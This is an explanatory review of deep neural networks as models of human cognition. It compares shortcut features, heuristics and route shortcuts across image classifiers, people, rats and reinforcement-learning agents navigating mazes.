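# Deep neural networks as models of human cognition: where they take the same shortcuts as people and where they do not

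## Networks that learn a task and the people they are compared with

Cognitive scientists study how people perceive, remember, reason and choose. One of their main tools is the cognitive model, a system meant to explain how or why people behave as they do in a task. For decades they mostly built these models by hand, but many now also use deep neural networks, the type of program behind current image recognition and chatbots. They train a network on a task that people can perform, give the same test to the network and a group of volunteers, and compare the answers. A network and a person can be right equally often for different reasons, so similar scores alone are weak evidence that the network explains how people do the task. Naming the main object in a photograph is a convenient task for showing this, because some networks now do it about as accurately as people.

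### How a network learns a task

A neural network consists of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019, *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*). The units form layers. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer receives the pixels, the last has one unit for each possible label, such as "cat" or "shovel", and the layers in between are called hidden layers. A deep network has more than one hidden layer. Networks that approach human accuracy on photographs typically have ten or more, with over a million units in all.

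The weights hold whatever the network has learned, and they usually start as small random numbers, so an untrained network can only guess. The most common way to train a network is supervised learning, which uses labelled examples. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) gives the example of a collection of pictures, each marked "cat" or "non-cat". A loss function expresses the gap between the network's output and the correct label as a single number, L. Training then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing it with w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step and ∂L/∂w measures how much the loss changes with that weight. An algorithm called backpropagation computes these derivatives efficiently for all the weights. Repeating these steps over many pictures reduces the network's errors.

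A large network can get its training pictures right and still fail on new ones, so researchers hold back part of their collection to test it. They usually split the collection at random. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a random split gives the test pictures the same regularities as the training pictures. If most of the cows in the collection stand on grass, a network that responds to grass will score well on both sets.

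Many tasks do not provide a correct label for each step. A chess player learns the result only at the end of the game, and it does not show which moves were good. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions, receives rewards for some outcomes, and learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Rothschild describes a common method for chess, in which the network learns to predict how promising the current position is, using its own estimates from later in the game as targets. This gives the training procedure a series of small prediction errors to reduce, as before, instead of only a distant reward.

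People usually bring experience from earlier tasks to a new one, however. Someone who has learned five card games picks up a sixth quickly. Meta-learning imitates this by training a network on many related tasks, so that it learns how to learn a new one. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, give the example of a biologist who has found three insects of an unknown species, 16, 12 and 15 centimetres long, and wants to predict the length of the next. Their average length is 14.3 centimetres. Suppose that the mean lengths of insect species cluster around 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 3, and that individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior knowledge with evidence, then gives a slightly lower prediction of about 13.8 centimetres.

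Binz and colleagues trained a network on lengths from a series of simulated species, with an outer loop adjusting its weights over the whole series. The trained network could then predict the next length in a species from the previous ones without further changes to its weights. By the end of training, its predictions closely resembled those of Bayes' rule, though nobody had programmed the rule into it.

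The choice of tasks determines what a network acquires in this way. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, give the example of a network that must repeatedly learn a new visual category from a few pictures. If shape defines the category every time, the network should come to favour shape in later tasks, and likewise for colour. Practice at learning can also make a network's representations more like people's. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, started from existing image networks and trained a further network on thousands of small picture-sorting tasks, without any human responses. The resulting representations were better than the original ones at predicting which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out. A comparison network that saw the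 same tasks, but never had to work out from examples which task it was facing, did worse in most of the tests.

### Hand-built models and end-to-end learning

The older kind of cognitive model, the cognitive process model, combines a few interpretable components, such as noise in the senses and a criterion for deciding (Ma and Peters, 2020, *A neural network walks into a lab*). It typically has fewer than 20 parameters, which researchers adjust to fit an individual person's responses. Its input is usually a handful of features the modeller has picked. To model how people tell cats from dogs, a researcher might reduce each photograph to ear shape and snout length, add noise to both measurements, and propose a rule for weighing them.

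Each part of such a model is an explicit, testable hypothesis. But people may not use ear shape at all, and it is hard to find a short list of features that works for every photograph.

End-to-end learning means training one network from raw input to final answer, with no hand-built steps in between. The network develops its own features because they reduce the loss; researchers don't tell it to look for ears, for example. Its parameters, which Ma and Peters put at anywhere from a thousand to a billion, are set to perform the task well, not to fit human responses. The resulting network is hard to interpret, and critics complain that using one to model the mind replaces one black box with another.

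The loss may be worth accepting in the study of shortcuts. The designer of a process model probably built in any shortcut it takes, whereas an end-to-end network's shortcuts arise from the task, the data and the network's structure. If people take the same shortcut, those factors are candidate explanations for why they do.

### The same score from different parts of a picture

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared several hundred networks with five people who had spent long hours labelling photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The accuracy of 111 networks (30 percent) fell within the human range.

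*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compares the parts of a picture that networks and people use to recognize an object. The human data come from an online game in which a player marks the parts of a picture that seem most useful for recognizing the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a computer partner tries to name the object. Together, the marks of many players form a map of the picture's important regions. For the networks, Fel and colleagues computed a corresponding map of how strongly each pixel affects the output.

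Players tended to choose the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the spade of a shovel. Networks drew more on the surroundings, and Linsley and colleagues give examples in which they relied on backgrounds and even on watermarks. Of 84 networks, the one that best matched the players reached only 38 percent of the agreement that groups of players had with one another.

Some of that gap may come from the measurements. Players mark what they judge to be useful, though they may not know exactly what visual information they use, while a network's map is calculated. Still, people don't need a watermark to recognize a shovel.

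### Three meanings of "shortcut"

A network that identifies an object by its background seems to have taken a shortcut. Researchers use the word, or the idea, in three senses that are easy to confuse.

A *route shortcut* is a path to a goal that is shorter than the route already learned. For example, a woman who has always walked to the station around two sides of a park might cut across the grass instead. To do that on purpose, she needs some idea of where the station is, so taking a route shortcut can be a sign that someone knows more than their usual route.

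A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb for making judgments using only part of the available information. For example, a tourist might choose the fullest restaurant on the street without reading any menus. This saves effort and often works.

A *shortcut feature* is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. Grass is such a cue for a network that learned to recognize cows from pictures of pastures, so the network may fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues compare relying on such cues to memorizing a chapter for an exam, which helps students on a multiple-choice test but not on questions that require understanding.

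The boundaries between senses of "shortcut" are not always sharp, and whether a cue counts as a shortcut feature depends partly on what the task was meant to test. Still, a finding about one sense does not carry over to another. For example, a network's reliance on backgrounds is not evidence of whether it could find its way across a park.

### Why use networks as models of people?

Rothschild lists several large differences between networks and people. Networks train on far more data than any person encounters, their learning algorithms have no known counterpart in biology, and they fail in ways that people do not. Rothschild still argues that they are a reasonable provisional model, because there is no well-developed theory of the mechanisms of human learning, and because systems that learn to recognize objects or use language have to solve problems similar to those people solve.

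They also have an advantage over most hand-built models because they can work on much the same material as people. Frank and Goodman (2026), in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, call this being "stimulus-computable". A researcher can play the same recording to a volunteer and a network, as Alavilli and McDermott (2026) did in *From sound to source* with everyday sounds, some of them distorted or mixed with others. Networks that had learned to recognize sounds in busy scenes came close to human accuracy, and in many conditions the same changes made the task harder for networks and people.

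In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks respond more like people when they are given images of objects rather than descriptions of them. The networks did memory tasks, such as judging whether two objects presented one after the other belong to the same category. Some networks received images, and others received codes that stated each object's category, identity, position, rotation and size. The codes made the tasks easier, so the researchers compared the two groups at similar accuracy. Across trials, the image-fed networks' responses correlated more strongly with people's in all 18 task conditions, by about 0.2 on average.

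The researchers then fed images to networks whose memory component had been trained on codes, and these networks' agreement with people rose to the level of the image-fed group. Most of the difference therefore came from the input. Even so, the best network agreed with people much less than groups of people agreed with each other. The learning was also not fully end to end, because the images first passed through a ready-made vision network whose weights stayed fixed.

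Networks also permit experiments that nobody could carry out on people, such as raising a child with different ears or in a world with different sounds. Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, did the equivalent with networks that judge pitch. They changed the simulated inner ear or the training sounds, then trained the networks again from scratch.

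### From training to the laboratory

People come to an experiment with an evolved brain and a lifetime of experience, and Ma and Peters argue that a network should also have some preparation beforehand. They distinguish three stages of training, which studies combine in different ways.

Researchers first pre-train the network, ideally on something that brains also had to master outside the laboratory, such as recognizing objects under changing light and from many angles. They then train it on the laboratory task, which might be to decide within half a second whether a partly hidden picture shows an animal. Ma and Peters advise keeping this stage short, for instance by leaving the pre-trained layers unchanged and training only a simple classifier on top of them. With enough retraining almost any network would master the task, so researchers could learn little about the pre-training from its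 success. In the last, optional stage, researchers fit the network to human behaviour. They may adjust only how confident its answers are, or they may train the entire network on people's responses. Ma and Peters are wary of training the entire network this way, because a powerful network can be expected to reproduce the responses it was trained on.

If a network takes a shortcut that people also take, it may have copied it from the volunteers' answers if the shortcut appears only after the network is fitted to them, but not if it appears before any fitting. Storrs and Kriegeskorte caution that similar scores are weak evidence that a network and a person compute the answer in a similar way.

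For each experiment, the question is whether the network and the people arrive at the same shortcut when given the same task, and if so, why. The cause could be the training environment (which situations a learner meets and how often), perceptual resources (what the senses deliver and how precisely), or a limit on how much the learner can store or compute. Researchers can change any of these in a network and train it again. Suppose that a network with few units learns the tourist's rule about full restaurants, while a larger one trained on the same evenings out also takes the menus into account. Limited capacity would then be one possible reason why tourists use the rule.

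## What makes something a shortcut

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends partly on the circumstances, just as the value of a rule of thumb does. A tourist's rule of choosing the fullest restaurant works well in a town where most of the diners are locals who know the food, but next to a cruise terminal, the fullest restaurant may just be the one closest to the ship. A small experiment with pictures of stars and moons illustrates how shortcut features depend on circumstances.

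### Several rules that fit the same pictures

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the arrangement, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell stars from moons by their location.

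People would normally tell the stars from the moons by shape. But *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by some of the same researchers, points out that nothing in the training pictures favours shape over location. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The table compares these rules with two worse ones.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | Objects moved | Sizes changed |
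|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorize the training pictures | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by location | works | works | fails | works |
| Count the white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works | works |

Geirhos and colleagues classify rules by the tests they pass. A rule that works on the training pictures but not on new ones of the same kind is overfitted, meaning it depends on details of those particular pictures. A shortcut works on new pictures of the same kind but fails an out-of-distribution test, in which the pictures differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works on both kinds of new pictures.

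The last two columns are both out-of-distribution tests, but they expose different shortcuts. A researcher who only moved the objects might conclude that a pixel-counting network had learned to recognize shapes.

A network's structure can rule out some shortcuts. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have used location in this way. Networks also tend to learn an unintended cue if it is less noisy than the intended ones, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey by Steinmann and colleagues.

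### When ignoring information helps

Psychologists long assumed that a heuristic saves effort but loses some accuracy. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) treat the loss of accuracy as an open question. They also count unconscious processes as heuristics, so the term can apply to neural networks.

A baseball player trying to catch a high ball can ignore its spin and the wind. He only has to watch the ball and adjust his running speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, which takes him to where the ball will land. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) add in *Homo Heuristicus* that this works only if the ball is already high in the air.

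They argue that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate even when the information costs nothing. Their explanation starts from a standard formula:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If we fit the same type of model to many samples of data, bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the fitted models. Variance is how much the models differ from sample to sample, and noise is the part of the data that no model can predict.

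Gigerenzer and Brighton show how a simpler model can predict better, using a fictional town where the temperature over the year follows a cubic curve. They fitted curves of varying complexity to samples of 30 noisy readings. A quadratic curve is too simple to match the true pattern, so it is biased. A tenth-degree curve is flexible enough to match it, but also bends to follow the noise in each sample. The quadratic curve made better predictions because its lower variance more than made up for its bias.

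With more readings, noise would distort the flexible curve less. Whether a heuristic beats a more complex method therefore depends on the amount of data and the structure of the environment that produced it. Gigerenzer and his colleagues call the match between a heuristic and its environment "ecological rationality."

Someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players can use a simple heuristic and predict that this player will win. *Environments That Make Us Smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2007) reports that predictions based on which players amateurs recognized were right for 72 percent of men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, against 69 percent for the experts' ratings. The heuristic works because people talk about successful players. It can also help people guess which of two cities is larger, but few apply it to Chernobyl because they know it isn't famous for its size.

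A simple heuristic has predicted flu more accurately than a much more complex method. Google Flu Trends, which Google ran until 2015, used searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Its first version combined 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a heuristic that uses last week's share as the prediction for this week. From 2007 to 2015, the heuristic was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

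Google trained its model on years when flu came in winter, and the model underestimated the swine flu outbreak in the summer of 2009. The season had, in effect, become a shortcut feature. The heuristic contains no seasonal pattern, so it could adapt quickly.

The comparison somewhat favours the heuristic because it starts from the previous week's official figure, while Google's estimates came from searches. A two-parameter regression on the same figure did about as well. Still, the case shows that a heuristic is different from a shortcut feature, since a model with dozens of variables can depend on a shortcut feature and a rule that uses a single number can avoid it.

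### A shorter route can take more knowledge

Route shortcuts, unlike heuristics, interest psychologists because they may be a sign of extra knowledge. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who coined the term "cognitive map" in 1948, thought an animal with such a map could take a direct path it had never used before.

Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, lists simpler explanations for an apparent shortcut that researchers have to rule out before concluding that an animal has a cognitive map. The animal may have travelled the path before, kept track of its own turns and distances (path integration), or recognized a familiar landmark from a new angle and headed for it. In one experiment, honeybees flew directly between two feeding sites they had learned to reach separately. Other researchers either could not repeat the finding or could do so only when prominent landmarks were visible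 near the other site. Bennett concluded that no study of any animal, including humans, had ruled out all the simpler explanations.

The dispute continues in more recent work. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* reports that mice trained to find food at two sites took a direct path between them that they had not practised. The researchers credit signals from the animals' own movement, which Bennett would want to rule out before speaking of a map.

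Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut feature could explain its performance. In maze studies, by contrast, taking a shortcut is the impressive behaviour, which researchers try to explain more simply.

### Rule, task, environment and perceiver

To say that a shortcut feature fails when conditions change leaves open which conditions matter, and for whom.

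Steinmann and colleagues define shortcuts relative to a task, which specifies a target to predict and which input features count as relevant to it. If any other feature correlates with the target, they call the correlation spurious, and a model that relies on it is taking a shortcut. One of their examples is a network that sorts pictures into land birds and water birds. A lake in the background is irrelevant if the aim is to judge by the bird itself. But if the aim is to judge by habitat, the network should use the lake, and the shape of the bird becomes the spurious cue.

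They also distinguish spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that exist only in a particular dataset. The correlation between water birds and watery backgrounds is of the first kind, because water birds spend more time on water. But if a photographer signed only the pictures of water birds, the signature would predict the label only in that collection. A network that relies on the background will therefore often classify pictures from elsewhere correctly, unlike one that relies on the signature.

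A feature can be useful for prediction even if it has no causal effect on the target. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon affects both, so a model could predict the tidal range fairly well from the brightness, even though the brightness doesn't affect the tides. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it reflects a stable natural pattern.

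A cue is a shortcut for a learner, whether a person or a network, if the learner relies on it and it works in the training environment but fails in another environment where the learner is also supposed to do the task. The learner must also have had access to a cue that works in both environments. Otherwise, every unavoidable mistake would count as a shortcut.

#### The cow on the grass

Suppose that 95 of every 100 large animals in pastures are cows and the other five are horses, and that on beaches the numbers are reversed. Someone with a clear view of an animal sees a shape that a cow is 1,000 times as likely as a horse to produce. In fog, a cow is only twice as likely as a horse to produce the shape they see.

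Bayes' rule multiplies the odds based on the setting by the odds based on the shape. If the animal is a cow on a beach, the person with the clear view gets odds of 1,000 to 19 in favour of a cow, a probability of about 98 percent. The person in the fog gets 2 to 19, or less than 10 percent, and will probably answer "horse".

Both people gave the setting the same weight, and the one in the fog made a mistake. Relying on the setting was still reasonable for that person, because it made the best use of a poor view. A network that receives a sharp picture and still relies on the grass fails to use a better cue. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled green hills without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep. People also recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings, but they depend on those surroundings much less than such networks do.

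#### The rat and the paint

Rats in an Oxford laboratory seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in wall colour, but they were smelling the paint. Their apparent colour discrimination was surprising because rats, though not colour-blind, are poor at telling similar colours apart, as *Conserved visual capacity of rats under red light* notes. It disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues have the story from a personal communication, not a published experiment, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

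Smell was a shortcut feature because the researchers wanted to test colour vision. For a rat trying to get through the maze, smell was a reliable cue, and probably a better one than colour. A person in the same maze might use the colours and never notice the smell. If the researchers had been testing smell, the person's use of colour would have been the shortcut.

#### The listener with one ear plugged

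A sound from the right is usually louder in the right ear, because the head blocks some of it from reaching the left. This difference in loudness is a good guide to direction, especially for high-pitched sounds. But with a plug in the right ear, the same sound may seem to come from further to the left. Stereo recordings use this difference to make a singer seem to stand between two loudspeakers.

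It would be odd to call the cue a shortcut feature just because it clearly fails under some conditions. Bell and Wang point out that no rule can work in all possible environments, so if a single failure were enough, every correlation would be spurious. For most listeners, the situations that matter have two working ears and real sources of sound. Someone who has just lost part of the hearing in one ear has to locate sounds under different conditions, and the cue may now mislead them every day.

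Sounds also reach the nearer ear slightly earlier. A listener who could hear this time difference but relied only on loudness to locate sounds would be using a heuristic, whether or not it led to mistakes.

### Who decides what the intended solution is?

In the laboratory, the experimenter usually decides which solution to a task is the intended one and which is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Volunteers can read the instructions and guess what the experimenter has in mind, but a network that learns from labelled pictures gets only the pictures and the labels.

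Researchers disagree about what is wrong with an unintended shortcut. One network learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from a metal token that technicians placed in the corner of the image. The token showed which hospital had taken the X-ray, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Bell and Wang ask whether the fault is that the token is irrelevant to the disease, that the method fails at new hospitals, that a doctor wouldn't use it, or that it could harm patients.

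A review of 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations found four kinds of objection to them. The most common was failure to generalize, raised in 44 percent of the papers, followed by irrelevance (36 percent), harm (28 percent) and being unlike what a human would do (18 percent). Some papers raised more than one objection. Only 4 percent used a causal definition, although in statistics the term means a correlation without a causal link.

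Judging a rule by how well it generalizes still requires someone to choose where the rule should work, even though generalization looks like the most objective standard. Bell and Wang note that a classifier may pass a test with pictures from another city and fail one with pictures from another continent.

Likeness to humans is a poor standard for deciding what counts as a shortcut when comparing networks with people. If a shortcut is by definition a cue that people wouldn't use, then people and networks can never share one. Researchers who objected on these grounds to a network identifying animals by fur instead of shape would be assuming a difference from people before testing anyone. The philosopher Cameron Buckner's criticism that networks are held to unfair standards would also apply to them.

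Outside the laboratory, there may be nobody to choose the task and environment that determine whether a rule is a shortcut feature. For example, no one specified how people should locate sounds or recognize cows. Without that choice, we can't say whether a rule is a shortcut feature, but experimenters can still test which cues a learner relies on. They can move the star to another corner and see whether the network and the person change their answers.

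## Taking a shorter route: people and trained agents in mazes

If someone has learned one way through a maze and a shorter way is open, the path they choose is evidence of what they know about the maze. Researchers have run this test with rats and people, and more recently with agents, which are programs that choose actions in a simulated world.

Psychologists who study navigation distinguish several kinds of knowledge. Landmark knowledge lets a person recognize a church or a fountain and use it to work out where they are. Route knowledge is a sequence of places and turns, such as "left at the church, then right at the bridge". Survey knowledge covers the layout of an area, including the direction and distance from one place to another even if the person has never walked between them. It is close to what Tolman called a cognitive map, and it lets people plan new routes.

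### A maze with two solutions

The test began with rats. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes a plus-shaped maze in which rats ran from one arm to food in another, and both arms stayed the same throughout training. A rat could learn where the food was relative to a shiny disc outside the maze, or learn to make the same turn every time. Both solutions produced the same behavior during training, so the experimenters moved the disc to the opposite side of the room and watched which way the rats went.

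The version for people, called the dual-solution paradigm, uses a virtual maze. Hegarty, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Differences in Wayfinding Strategies*, describe the usual procedure. The experimenters first take each participant along a fixed route several times, past a series of landmarks. They then place the participant somewhere in the maze and name a landmark to find. The participant can follow the learned route or try a new path, which is often shorter. Researchers summarize the choices in a solution index:

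solution index = successful trials that used a shortcut ÷ all successful trials

Someone who always follows the learned route scores 0, and someone who always takes a shortcut scores 1. Some studies count only the trials on which a shortcut was available.

People differ widely on this measure. According to Hegarty and colleagues, some participants always follow the route, some always take shortcuts, and most do a bit of both. Young men take more shortcuts than young women on average, but one study found no such difference in middle age, when both sexes mostly kept to the route. In a related maze task in *Neural signatures of reinforcement learning correlate with strategy adoption during spatial navigation*, 16 of 27 people took the shortest path at least 60 percent of the time. The others tended to follow a route they had settled on earlier, though nobody used one strategy exclusively.

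Finding a shortcut is also hard for people who are looking for one. *Tracing a Route and Finding a Shortcut* reports that 50 of 116 participants (43 percent) found one of the two shortest routes when asked to. Another 23 took a slightly longer route, 24 took the route they had learned or one barely shorter, and 18 took a route much longer than the learned one.

In a famous experiment from the 1940s, Tolman and his colleagues blocked a path that rats had learned and offered them a fan of new corridors. The rats tended to choose the corridor leading most directly to the food, but they could have been heading for a light that hung above it. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, built a virtual copy of the maze for people. Without a distinctive cue near the goal, participants did not pick the most direct corridor.

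### Padua and Salt Lake City

Where people live may affect how they navigate. Salt Lake City has a regular grid of streets, many named by compass direction, and mountains that are visible from almost everywhere. Padua has narrow, winding streets between tall buildings. *Effects of home environment structure on navigation preference and performance* (Barhorst-Cates, Meneghetti and colleagues, 2021) compared 56 students from each city. The researchers expected the Salt Lake City students to take more shortcuts, because people from grid cities often give directions by compass point, which suggests survey knowledge.

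The students watched three one-minute videos of a route past 12 objects, then had 39 seconds to reach each object they were asked to find. The average solution index was higher in Padua (0.57) than in Salt Lake City (0.45), the opposite of the prediction. The Padua students were also better at pointing to places in their own city, with an average error of 16 degrees, compared with 33 for the Salt Lake City students. Barhorst-Cates and colleagues suggest that an irregular city is harder to learn and so gives people more practice at working out its layout.

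This is weak evidence for an effect of the home city. Because of a technical error, all the Salt Lake City students were tested in one maze and most of the Padua students in another, so the mazes may account for some of the difference. When the researchers counted near misses as successes, the gap shrank (0.51 against 0.43) and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Individual differences were also larger than the difference between the cities, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 in each group.

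The shortcuts may not even have helped. Both groups found fewer than half of the objects. The paper's results show that people who preferred shortcuts found fewer objects, but its discussion describes the opposite relationship. If the results are right, following the known route was the safer choice under a time limit.

### Agents trained by reward

In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents in mazes that differed in how often a shortcut was open, a design inspired by the comparison of the two cities.

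Their maze is a square with a corridor along the top. The goal, which the agent cannot see, is at one end of the corridor, and the agent starts at a random position below it. The agent can always reach the goal by going round to the corridor's entrance. A pink wall blocks a shorter way in, but at the start of each attempt the simulation removes it with probability p. All the other walls are white.

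The agent perceives the maze through 12 sight lines. Each one gives the distance to the nearest wall as one number and the wall's colour as two (one for white and one for pink), so the network receives 36 numbers at every step. It passes them to a recurrent layer of 64 units, whose activity carries over from one step to the next and so works as a memory. One branch then gives the probabilities of four actions: turning left, turning right, moving forward and staying put. Another branch predicts how much reward is still to come.

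The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for anything else. An attempt ends after 200 steps if it has not succeeded. Nobody tells the agent to prefer short paths, but the training method values a reward less the later it arrives. If the agent reaches the goal on step n, the value of the reward at the start is

G = γⁿ⁻¹

where γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ were 0.99, for example, a path of 40 steps would be worth 0.68 and a path of 60 steps 0.55. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the shorter path once it has tried both.

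Liu and Borisyuk trained each agent with a fixed value of p. At 36 points during training, they froze a copy of the network and tested it 50 times with the pink wall in place and 50 times without it. All the agents soon learned the long way, but some learned the shortcut faster than others. By the end of training, agents with p = 0.1 used the shortcut on about half of the attempts when it was open, while agents with p = 0.3 or more used it nearly every time. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.8 made almost no difference to the final result. Liu and Borisyuk think the agents with less exposure might have caught up with longer training.

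#### What the units encoded

Liu and Borisyuk also examined activity in the recurrent layer. Many units came to respond to particular parts of the maze, such as a corner or the corridor. These responses became stable early in training, at about the time the agents mastered the long way. The agents kept getting better at using the shortcut long afterwards, so using it well required more than a stable code for location.

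Liu and Borisyuk then measured each unit's sensitivity to the pink wall by comparing its activity with the wall present and absent. Early in training this sensitivity fell, but it fell less in agents that saw the wall more often. Later the order reversed, and the agents that had seen the wall least often but had learned to use the shortcut well became the most sensitive to it. They conclude that using a cue for navigation strengthens its representation more than seeing it often does.

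The activity of the whole layer also indicated where the agent was heading. Even in the same place, an agent about to take the shortcut and one about to take the long way could have networks in different states. This difference might have reflected only what the agents had seen on the way, so the researchers replayed one agent's recorded actions through all the networks. The two kinds of journey still became easier to tell apart as training progressed.

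#### One wall, two roles

The pink wall is both the maze's only landmark and the door to its shortcut, so raising p gives an agent more practice with the shortcut and fewer chances to see the landmark. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. The measure of sensitivity has a similar problem, because a trained agent takes a different path when the wall is gone. A unit may respond differently because the pink is missing or because the agent is in a different place or heading to one. Liu and Borisyuk acknowledge that the cue and the shortcut are coupled. One way to separate them would be to colour the wall at random, regardless of whether it will open.

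The same coupling weakens the comparison with the two cities. Liu and Borisyuk liken agents with p = 0.1 to people from Salt Lake City, who have few shortcuts and constant landmarks, and agents with p = 0.8 to people from Padua. But the mountains around Salt Lake City stay visible when someone finds a shortcut.

No people took part in the study. The agents had already used the shortcut in training, whereas participants in the dual-solution paradigm have never walked theirs. Bennett's simpler explanations for an apparent shortcut include having travelled the path before. An agent that turns into the corridor when it sees no pink may have learned two routes and a signal for choosing between them, without any survey knowledge.

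Liu and Borisyuk propose making the human test more like the agents' training by leading participants through the middle of the maze a few times before testing them. They predict that the first few demonstrations would greatly increase shortcut use and that further ones would add little.

The order of training could matter as well as the amount. University of Utah Health's *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning* (2026) describes a *Nature Neuroscience* study by Jack Bowler, Jim Heys and their colleagues, in which networks and mice learned to tell whether two signals lasted equally long. Both did better on the full task if they had started with a simpler one, and poorly structured training led to predictable errors. The task did not involve a maze, so the results are not direct evidence about shortcuts, but they are a reason to vary when an agent first encounters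 the open wall. Liu and Borisyuk mixed open and closed attempts at random from the start.

### Finding the way without a known route

In *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025) tested people and networks on much the same task. Every trial used a new environment, so neither could rely on a familiar route.

The 401 participants in the three experiments moved around an 8-by-8 grid, where each square held either a picture of a different object or an obstacle. First they saw the grid from above with the objects hidden. They clicked on a series of squares to reveal between 2 and 16 landmarks, and then on one more to reveal the goal. They then started from an unfamiliar square four steps from the goal, and could see only the object they were on and its immediate neighbours.

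Participants could make each move by clicking an arrow for up, down, left or right, or by clicking a picture of a neighbouring object. Both methods led to the same squares. The pictures appeared in random order, so their position on the screen gave no hint of direction. Lan and colleagues took clicking an arrow as a sign that the person was thinking about the direction of the goal, and clicking a picture as a sign that they were thinking about which object came next.

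People clicked arrows on 74 percent of their moves in open grids and 64 percent in grids with obstacles. They were more likely to click a picture if it showed the goal, a landmark or an object they had already passed. In other words, they headed in the general direction of the goal and switched to known connections when they recognized something. They needed fewer steps when they could use both arrows and pictures than when they could use only arrows, and far fewer than when they could use only pictures. The researchers registered their main hypotheses before running a second experiment, which confirmed the switch near landmarks and goals.

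#### The networks' solution

Lan and colleagues trained 20 recurrent networks by meta-learning, with a new grid on every trial and a reward for reaching the goal. The networks received rough coordinates for the goal and the landmarks instead of studying a map. The errors in these coordinates were modelled on those people made when asked where the objects had been. The typical error was about 1.9 squares in each direction for a landmark seen only once, and smaller for landmarks seen more often.

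The trained networks chose arrows on 73 percent of their moves. Although they were not trained on people's choices, they favoured the same pictures as people did: those near the goal, near landmarks and at places they had already visited. Lan and colleagues infer that the human strategy is close to optimal for this task, provided that the networks' strategy is too.

However, the researchers had built one human limit, imprecise memory, into the networks. The match therefore suggests why someone with such a memory would mix the two strategies, but not why people's memories are imprecise. The networks also had far more practice. They trained for more than eight billion steps, while participants in the first experiment completed 32 trials. The participants had presumably already learned their strategy from a lifetime of finding their way around.

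Different units in the networks supported the two strategies. Switching off the ten units most closely tied to the arrow choices hurt performance most when only arrows were available, and switching off the ten most closely tied to the picture choices hurt it most when only pictures were available.

*Zero-shot spatial planning in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lan, Hunt and Summerfield, 2024), a short report on the same project, connects navigation by direction with earlier work by Banino and colleagues (2018). Banino's networks learned to take shortcuts in a three-dimensional environment and developed units resembling grid cells, brain cells that fire at regularly spaced locations. Many researchers think grid cells help animals work out the direction to a goal. Lan and colleagues found no strong evidence of such units in their own networks, which still navigated by direction.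 One possible reason for the difference is that Banino's training included supervised learning as well as reward.

#### Where people and networks differed

Obstacles slowed the networks overall but had no clear overall effect on people. Being limited to arrows hindered people more in grids with obstacles than in open ones, but it hindered the networks slightly less when there were obstacles. The restrictions also hindered the networks more than they hindered people. On a logarithmic scale of steps, the effect of being limited to arrows was about three times as large for the networks as for people, and the effect of being limited to pictures was about twice as large.

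The networks were also much more alike than the people were. Lan and colleagues had trained them all on the same kinds of grid, and suggest that varying the training environments might reproduce some of the human diversity. Liu and Borisyuk's agents show that this can work in principle, since changing p alone produced agents with different habits.

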